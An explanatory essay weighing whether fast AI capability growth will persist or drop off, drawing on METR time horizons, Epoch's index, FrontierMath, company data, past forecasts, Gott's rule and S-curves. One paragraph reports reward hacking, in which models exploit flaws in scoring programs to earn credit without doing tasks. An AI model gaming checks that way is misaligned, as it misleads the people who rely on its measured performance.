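# Will rapid AI progress continue, or drop off after a few years of focused research?

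## The two assumptions and what each one claims

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on an assumption about how fast the abilities of the best systems will grow each year. The persistence assumption is that the fast pace of recent years will last several more years. The drop-off assumption is that researchers will spend a few years working hard on the problems that remain, and then the pace will fall sharply within about a year. Two people who agree about what AI can do today can still expect very different worlds in 2030 if they disagree about which assumption is right.

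For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts and reviewed evidence available up to October 2025. They judged it plausible that AI progress would stall, slow down, continue rapidly or accelerate by 2030, and they did not assign probabilities to these outcomes.

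### How developers build and improve current systems

Most leading systems begin as large language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text and it predicts what comes next. A training program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. This cycle repeats over trillions of pieces of data. Performance rises fairly regularly as developers add parameters, data and computation, and researchers call these patterns scaling laws. They are trends in past data, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, and nothing guarantees that further scaling will keep producing useful gains.

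After pretraining, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. At first the rewards came mainly from human raters. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics puzzles or code. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, and if the answer is right, the training program adjusts the parameters to make similar reasoning more likely. Developers can also use correct solutions as training data for the next model. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in 2025 and updated in October 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of doctoral-level science questions in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI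 applied the new method to an existing model to produce o1, which scored 70% on the same questions, about level with people who hold doctorates in the relevant fields.

Developers can improve a model further in two ways after training. One is to let it think for longer about each question, which takes more computation with every use. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the company let it think for up to 100 times longer than normal. The other is to turn the model into an agent by giving it a memory and tools such as a web browser. The model makes a plan and takes an action, the software feeds the result back, and the model revises the plan until it reaches the goal.

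Agents explain why progress can feel sudden. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. The longest task that it completes with even odds grows from six or seven steps to about 69, so a tenfold cut in errors buys a roughly tenfold longer task. (This simple calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one.)

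All of this draws on two inputs, training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model. 80,000 Hours puts its growth in the era of modern neural networks at more than fourfold a year, with spending growing 2.5-fold, chips getting 1.3 times faster, and a better fit between chips and AI work adding another factor of 1.3. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute developers need over time to reach the same performance, and 80,000 Hours puts this improvement at threefold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite a similar estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a 2.8-fold improvement a year.

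Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If algorithmic gains stopped while compute kept growing, effective compute would still grow fourfold a year, or threefold if only the algorithms kept improving. Either way, it would double about half as often as before. Growth would slow much more than that only if both inputs faltered. That could happen, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a compute shortage would also slow algorithmic progress.

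### Rate, level and four possible paths

The rate of AI progress depends on how it is measured. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, maintains the best-known series of time-horizon measurements, mostly on software tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, the horizon at 50% success doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since.

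The level is the horizon itself, such as 16 hours. The rate is how many times the horizon doubles per year. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to twelve, the rate falls from three doublings a year to one, but the level still doubles every year.

With the rate counted in doublings per year, exact definitions of the four paths are possible:

- Persistence means that for at least three more years the rate stays between two thirds of its recent value and one and a half times that value.
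- A drop-off means that within twelve months the rate falls to a third or less of what it was, and then stays that low for at least a year.
- A gradual slowdown is any other lasting decline below two thirds of the recent rate.
- Acceleration means that the rate climbs above one and a half times its recent value and stays there.

The cut-offs are conventions, and someone could reasonably pick a quarter or a half instead of a third. The low rate must last a year so that an ordinary gap between two model releases doesn't count as a drop-off.

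A drop-off differs from a gradual slowdown more in how fast the rate of progress falls than in how far it falls. 80,000 Hours expects growth in compute and in the research workforce to run into limits around 2028 to 2032, unless AI overcomes them. Progress that used to take two years might then take five to seven, so the rate would be 29% to 40% of what it was. A decline of that size is close to the drop-off threshold, but 80,000 Hours expects it to be gradual.

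A drop-off is also different from a halt. The stall scenario of Hobbs and colleagues is close to a halt, with the time horizon doubling once more and then staying flat until 2030. They compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Their slowdown scenario is gentler than a drop-off, so the drop-off assumption falls between these two of their four scenarios. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), expects that even in a severe slowdown, capabilities could still grow as companies find new ways to build existing systems into products.

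The drop-off assumption also includes a cause, which is that researchers run out of problems they can solve quickly. A war over Taiwan, a recession or a strict law could slow progress just as sharply, but none of these would show that researchers had run out of such problems.

### A worked example

This example projects the 50% time horizon over three years, starting from 16 hours, a length the best models have now passed on METR's tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

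| Path | Doublings in years 1, 2 and 3 | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months throughout | 3, 3, 3 | about 8,200 hours (four working years) |
| Doubling every 12 months throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 128 hours (about three working weeks) |
| Every 4 months for one year, then every 12 months | 3, 1, 1 | 512 hours (about three working months) |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 30% slower | 2.4, 1.5, 1.1 | about 510 hours (about three working months) |

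These are illustrations, not forecasts. The first row shows persistence, the second a drop-off that starts immediately, and the third a drop-off after one more fast year. The fourth shows a gradual slowdown in which every doubling takes 30% longer than the last, the same rule Hobbs and colleagues use for their slowdown scenario.

Every path starts at the same level, so the gap between four working years and three working weeks comes entirely from the growth rate. The date of the drop-off also matters, because each extra year at the fast pace multiplies the final horizon by four. A forecaster who correctly predicts a drop-off but gets its date wrong by two years will miss the final horizon by a factor of 16.

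The last two rows end in almost the same place, so someone who looked only at the best models of 2029 could not tell whether progress had dropped off suddenly in 2027 or slowed gradually all along. Telling the two apart requires fairly frequent measurements along the way.

The table has no row for acceleration because the calculation stops giving meaningful results. For that scenario, Hobbs and colleagues make each doubling 10% shorter than the last. If the first takes four months, any number of doublings fits within 40 months, so the time horizon passes every finite length by then. They call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, and they do not extrapolate any scenario beyond tasks of one month, where they assume that the time horizon stops being a useful indicator. The same caution applies to the 8,200 hours in the first row.

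### An early statement of the question

In the 2022 essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a writer who uses the name porby gave a median date of about 2030 for AGI (artificial general intelligence). He defined AGI as AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misuse it or if its goals go wrong. To test the opposite view, he tried to write a believable story of the next twenty years with no extremely powerful AI and no other catastrophe, and could not. The story seemed to require all AI progress to stop at once, without a nuclear war or similar disaster to explain it.

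This is a good argument against an immediate halt, but a much weaker one against a drop-off. Twenty years of progress at a third of the old rate still equals nearly seven years at the old rate, which might be plenty to reach the systems porby had in mind. So one could accept his conclusion about the 2040s and still reject the persistence assumption for the next few years. A commenter on porby's essay did more or less that. He compared the text on the internet to coal, a rich but limited deposit that set off an industrial revolution. He suspected that the field would reach the limits of that text in the late 2020s or early 2030s and go through one last "AI winter", a period when progress and funding dry up, before a final push around 2040.

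### The best case for each assumption

The first reason to expect rapid progress to continue is that its causes are still at work. 80,000 Hours expect larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better agents all to keep delivering gains until at least 2028. In 2024 many observers thought the gains from ever-larger models were fading, but reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks then took over as the driver of progress, and the time horizon began to double faster than before. By the 80,000 Hours guide's count, a new driver like this has appeared every one or two years. This is hardly luck, because researchers can see when a method is running down and look for the next one. AI systems have also begun to do part of the research themselves. And people learn messy, open-ended jobs with a few decades of practice, so in principle a machine should be able to learn them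 too. Anyone who expects a sharp fall soon has to believe that most of these reasons will stop holding at nearly the same time.

The case for a drop-off is that the drivers of AI progress may well slow together, because they depend on each other. Part of the recent speed came from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, which used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. From here it can grow only as fast as total training compute. Developers have focused it on tasks with checkable answers, and a few more years of work may largely solve those. Models would still need to learn to do work that takes months, depends on context and has no quick test of success, and to keep learning on the job. If the current methods do not carry over, each new model will add less that customers will pay for. Revenue would then flatten and investors would hold back, leaving less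 money for chips and researchers when keeping up the pace requires both to grow exponentially. 80,000 Hours presents much of this argument as the strongest one against impressive progress by 2030, but does not expect progress to stop suddenly.

Both cases rest on premises that evidence can support or undermine:

- Persistence requires that the measured pace reflects real ability and is not mostly a product of the tests. It also requires that a trend of this age and speed usually has several years left in it.
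- The drop-off assumption requires that concentrated research uses up the easy gains faster than it uncovers new ones.
- It also requires that the remaining problems are harder in kind, so that methods which worked on checkable tasks do not transfer to them.
- Persistence requires money, chips and electricity to keep growing at something like recent rates, or else better algorithms to make up the difference.
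- If human research does slow, persistence requires AI systems to take over enough of the work to compensate, and the drop-off assumption requires that they cannot do so in time.
- The drop-off assumption carries an extra burden of timing. Enough of these supports must weaken within about a year of each other, and a few years from now. If they weaken one by one over a decade, the result is a gradual slowdown.

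## What the measurements show, and how earlier predictions fared

Rapid progress can persist only if the recent pace reflects real ability, so it matters how well that pace has been measured. The broadest evidence comes from METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Both began rising faster in 2024, and neither showed a slowdown by the autumn of 2026. Results are less impressive for real work inside AI companies, where AI reliably completes tasks that take people minutes, and the length of those tasks has grown slowly.

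### How METR times tasks and fits a curve

METR's chart of time horizons has an outsized influence on forecasts. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, reports that the AI Futures Project called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. That group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until progress is many times faster than before.

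The measurement begins with people. METR asks people with the right expertise to do a set of software and reasoning tasks and records how long they take. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), human time turned out to be a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. METR averages the successful human attempts to get one time for each task. AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

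P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, and t is the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h divided by 4^(1/b), so a model with a flat curve can have a long 50% horizon and a very short 80% one. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) relayed METR's first figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

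In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Period of model releases | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Doublings a year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 2.8 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 4.1 |

On the revised tasks, the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row still uses their old scores.

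The change of tasks cut the doubling time since 2024 by 20 days, mostly because it lowered the scores of early models and raised those of recent ones. METR thinks the trend changed slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected its modelling, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the fast rate, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about a month, so the correction explains little of the gap between the 89 days in the table and the four months that 80,000 Hours gives for the same period. The doubling time depends a good deal on which models and dates are included.

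METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and by September 2026 the best models had passed that length. METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, and the newest models fail few of its tasks. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Even Opus 4.5's shorter horizon of 320 minutes had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. So during 2026, this series could no longer be used to distinguish a moderate slowdown at the frontier from a moderate acceleration.

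METR responded in November with a broader set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America, relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, says in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

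### How robust the trend is

Two outside analysts reworked METR's data in the autumn of 2026. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. METR treats these times as exact, although some are based on a few attempts and others are guesses for tasks that no person finished. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

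An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number affects the measured level but not the rate of progress. The measured rate would be too low, however, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

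The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed of those years may come from how the scale works. That cannot explain the pace of 2025, when the horizon rose from 60 minutes in February to 320 in November, all of it in the difficult range above 30 minutes. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months over that period, or every 4.3 months if the March correction lowered the later figure by the full 20%.

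### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so that it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In a later update, with data up to September 2026, the rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year.

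In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on this index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year is a doubling every four months and 8 points a year is a doubling every seven or eight months, close to what METR found for the two periods. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the rule came from comparing the two series.

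A separate analysis by Epoch AI suggests that the speed-up may not be general. The three measures on which it found acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Progress did not clearly accelerate on WeirdML, a test that gives models no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to be confident.

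The latest evidence of acceleration comes from a single company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities on well-specified tasks more generally were improving at about twice the old rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If sustained, twice the old rate would meet the threshold for acceleration, but 1.3 times would not.

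Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate of progress without raising the frontier's.

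The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that reading but concedes that it was defensible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the internal models rule it out.

### FrontierMath and the problem of full marks

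Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even faster than the broad indices. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

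The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. This was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors may have lowered early scores somewhat, but they cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

Models now solve almost all of Tier 4, so it can no longer measure the rate of progress. Scores will stay flat whether AI stalls or doubles its pace. Epoch has moved on to a collection of 50 unsolved research problems, of which AI had solved six by September 2026. These problems are much harder, so the lower score doesn't show that progress has collapsed.

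Even scores well below 100% have no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "AI is hitting a wall" needs a scale on which each step always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. No measure of AI ability has this property. For example, three doublings of the time horizon within Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes represent much less improvement than three later doublings. At very long horizons, doublings might again represent less improvement, because a model that can manage a month-long project may already have most of the skills it needs for a year-long one. The horizon would then rise rapidly even though the underlying ability was improving no faster than before.

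A drop-off in doublings of the time horizon therefore need not be a drop-off in the index, or in useful work.

### Training for the test

Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret because companies quickly turn popular benchmarks into training goals, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. The best models typically score 0% to 5% on a new benchmark. Even if developers don't train on the test questions themselves, they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical, and scores then climb steeply. Lambert concludes that AI is getting very good at whatever tasks researchers choose to work on, but that a steep rise in scores does not show the same improvement on other tasks.

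This objection is stronger against a single benchmark such as FrontierMath than against a broad index, because a company would have to target dozens of tests to raise its index score, and doing that would improve the model at a wide range of things. But all of those tests might share a bias. Researchers prefer tasks that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those same tasks. A trend based on such tests will overstate progress on everything else, and adding more tests of the same kind will not correct this.

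Models can also earn credit for a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. When METR revised its task set, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on, as well as tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. Any cheating that METR misses makes the measured time horizon too long. This error could grow over time because more capable models are better at finding loopholes, and the measured growth rate would then be too high as well.

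### What happens on real work

The most direct way to check benchmarks is to measure how AI performs on work that people need done. OpenAI first published figures of this kind in September 2026, covering its researchers' use of coding agents from January to July. At the time, Naam read the figures as flat. If that reading was right, AI had made no progress on real research tasks during those months, even though benchmark scores rose sharply.

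In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update provided a longer series. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large for seven months, so the trend is hard to describe as flat.

Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same company's data because he uses the 80% horizon. He estimates it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and at about 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

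A rough calculation shows how both accounts can be right. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two pairs of success rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a doubling scale, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming dependable on short ones. The calculation is uncertain because it uses only two points for each date, and the 80% figures require a long extrapolation from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. But it suggests that users who could check the results and discard the failures saw fast progress in 2026, while those who needed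 the work to be right the first time saw very little.

The growth of the gap matters more than its size. A fixed gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, performance on real work would trail the benchmarks by some 20 months but improve just as fast. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmarks overstate how fast agents are improving at real work as well as how capable they are, and METR's trend could continue while progress on real work slows markedly. Four or five months of data cannot settle whether the gap is widening. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents improve. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster.

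Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

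METR's November tests found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These last results measure current performance, which can be low even when it is improving quickly. Agents that fail every test of judgment today might pass many of them in two years, as happened with mathematics. 80,000 Hours points out that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its older set, from a lower starting point. But nobody has yet measured performance on open-ended work, such as designing evaluations, over a long enough period to estimate a rate of progress.

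### Predictions that AI would hit a wall

People have predicted the end of rapid AI progress since it began. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that bigger neural networks would not bring reliable reasoning or understanding. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best time horizon on METR's tasks has since risen from under 4 minutes to more than 16 hours. The essay's complaint about reliability has held up better than its title, as the 80% horizons on real work show.

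Also in 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He said that no text explains this. Within months GPT-3.5 could fairly consistently predict what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 could do so easily.

LeCun's mistake is instructive because he named a specific ability that models would lack and explained why. He assumed that a model could learn only what some text states outright, but it could infer many facts about the physical world from text that takes them for granted. His broader view, that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, does not depend on this example and could still be correct.

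Believers in rapid progress have been too cautious as well. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 97% in September 2026, more than three years early. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents did not work and would need another decade. Two months later he tried some new ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

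Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research also proved low. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up from AI of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR later estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic. METR's figure is the total change of pace, and AI accounts for only part of it, but the forecast looks low even after allowing for that.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

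*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to overestimate progress. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025. When GPT-5 was released that month, the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the forecast was published. Commenters in tdo's thread also noticed that one of the forecast's curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, which one commenter called strong evidence against the whole curve.

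The commenter was right that no model would reach four hours that year, but judged the forecast too soon. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the forecast, while 80,000 Hours gives about three hours for the best models as of September. Naam objects more strongly to the next part of the forecast, in which AI would be handling software tasks that take people months by late 2026. Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, suggests 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models.

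Gradings of *AI 2027* put actual progress at roughly 65% to 75% of the pace the scenario described. At 70%, a year's worth of predicted events takes about 17 months. That is a significant error, and it compounds from year to year, but progress at this pace is far from a drop-off. Zvi argues that the doubling of pace METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than the scenario predicted, so on that point it may have been too slow.

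Forecasters as a group have also expected progress too soon. On Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has moved later since 2023.

Simple extrapolation has done fairly well by comparison. A 2025 essay, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, extended METR's two trends to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. Models would reach that length at the end of 2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and at the end of 2027 if it doubled every four. For September 2026, the slower trend implies a 50% horizon of about 3.5 hours and the faster trend about 12 hours, but the best models had already passed 16 hours. The essay favoured the faster trend, and progress on METR's tasks has so far been faster still. It also warned that these tasks are well defined and easy to score, unlike most real work, and the company data from 2026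 support that warning.

### What the record can prove

The failed predictions of a wall don't show that the next one will fail too, because they aren't a random sample. People remember Marcus's title and LeCun's table because events contradicted them quickly and publicly. A vague prediction that progress would be "slower than the enthusiasts think" attracts no attention when it comes true. And nobody in 2026 can mark a bold forecast of rapid progress by 2030 as wrong. A fair count would need a list of forecasts drawn up before anyone knew the results, each with a number and a date. LeCun's wall prediction included a clear test but no date, and Marcus's essay had neither. Todd's forecast had both, but he wasn't predicting a wall.

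Failed predictions of a drop-off are also weak evidence about whether one will happen later. Before any trend ends, people will have predicted its end too early, so we would expect a string of false alarms whether the trend had two years left or twenty.

Predictions that a current weakness of AI is permanent have a poor record, especially when they rest on a general idea of what neural networks can learn. A single disappointing release has also been a poor guide to later progress, as the reaction to GPT-5 shows. Forecasts that an already fast trend would steadily accelerate have mostly expected advances too early. But it is too soon to test a prediction made in 2025 that progress would fall sharply in 2028, once researchers had used up the tasks with checkable answers.

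## How long a trend can be expected to last

Forecasters can estimate how long rapid AI progress will last by looking at how long similar trends tend to last. The simplest method uses only the trend's age. It gives an 82% chance that progress will continue for the next three years under one reasonable choice of trend, and a 48% chance under another. A trend's age doesn't indicate how it will slow, but in the history of other technologies, single methods stalled abruptly while the wider trend they served slowed over many years.

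### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed the method in the journal *Nature*. Suppose that a process has lasted T years and that we observe it at a random moment in its life. The chance that it lasts at least t more years is then

P = T / (T + t)

The formula assumes that we are observing the process at a random moment in its life. Such a moment has an 82% chance of falling in the first 82% of that life, and the same rule holds for any other fraction. A process that has lasted T years will last at least t more only if those T years are no more than T/(T + t) of its whole life, so the chance of this is T/(T + t). Under this assumption, a process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has.

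Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The physicist Caves (2000) recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

### Which trend to count

To apply the rule to AI, one must decide when the trend began. These are the chances of three more years from late 2026:

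| Trend | Age | Chance of three more years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (neural networks with many layers), since 2012 | 14 years | 82% |
| METR's time-horizon series, since early 2019 | 7.75 years | 72% |
| The faster pace since early 2024 | 2.75 years | 48% |
| The faster pace that METR found at Anthropic, since October 2025 | about 1 year | 25% |

The 48% is the relevant figure for the assumption that the recent pace will persist. The other 52% includes both acceleration and a return to the older, slower trend, so it is not the figure for the drop-off assumption. If time horizons went from doubling every four months back to their average pace since 2019, they would still double about 1.9 times a year. That would be a slowdown, but a drop-off would mean one doubling a year or less.

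A drop-off would therefore also break the trend since 2019. Under Gott's rule, that trend has a 28% chance of ending within three years, but it could end in a gradual slowdown or an acceleration rather than a drop-off. Taken at face value, the rule implies that a drop-off by late 2029 has a probability below 28%.

The rule also conflicts with the drop-off assumption on timing. Under the rule, the pace since early 2024 has a 27% chance of ending in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, so the risk is highest now and shrinks as the trend gets older. The drop-off assumption is that a few more good years will be followed by a sharp fall, so support for it has to come from knowledge of the research itself.

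### Problems with the random moment

Caves gives examples in which the rule fails badly. The rule gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. An atom in an excited state has the same chance of decaying each minute however long it has already lasted, but under the rule its prospects improve with age.

The random-moment argument no longer applies once the age of a process is known. The chance that a process of age T will last to T + t is then the share that reached T + t among all processes of the same kind that reached T. For people, a life table gives this share. The result matches Gott's rule only when half the processes that reach any age go on to reach twice that age. Caves (2008) concludes that the rule is suitable only for things with no identifiable time scales.

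80,000 Hours expects growth in AI compute and research staff to meet limits around 2028 to 2032, and companies need years to build data centres and power plants. A wall can stand for another year with little further work, but at fourfold growth a year, three more years of the compute trend require 64 times as much computation. A process that needs ever larger inputs may become more likely to end as it ages, as a person becomes more likely to die, whereas under Gott's rule it would become less likely to end.

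Gott's rule also requires forecasters to look at the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful for AI. People study this trend because it has been unusually fast, and they often choose its starting date after seeing where the data turned upwards, as with the trend "since early 2024". The number of people asking how long it will last has also grown with the field. If that number doubled every two years until the trend ended, about half of everyone who ever asked would do so in its last two years. A typical forecaster would then be closer to the end than Gott's rule implies.

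The 48% is therefore a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI. Better information could raise or lower it a lot.

### Why early data cannot show the bend

A common objection to extrapolation is that nothing in a finite world grows exponentially forever. An epidemic spreads quickly until few people are left to infect, and then the total number of cases levels off, forming an S-curve, or sigmoid. On this view, the steep part of the AI charts is the lower half of such a curve.

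The objection is correct but gives little indication of when growth will slow. In this example, a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The columns differ only in the ceiling, K, and each S-curve follows the logistic formula y = K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t)), where t is years since the start.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 15.8 |
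| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

After six years, the lowest curve is only 6% below pure exponential growth. Measurements of AI are far less precise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, ran from about half the estimate to more than twice it. With errors of that size, a single measurement could not distinguish the first column from the last until about year 10, when the lowest curve is already halfway to its ceiling. Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* describes an S-curve with three numbers: how fast it grows at first, how fast it levels off, and where it levels off. Early data are enough to estimate only the first with any precision.

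The same formula also weakens the persistence assumption in two ways. First, a ceiling ten times higher delays the bend by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. Second, an S-curve that rises quickly also flattens quickly. With a four-month doubling time, the growth rate falls from 90% to a third of its early value in about 17 months. If recent time horizons followed a single logistic curve, the bend would look much more like a drop-off than a gradual slowdown.

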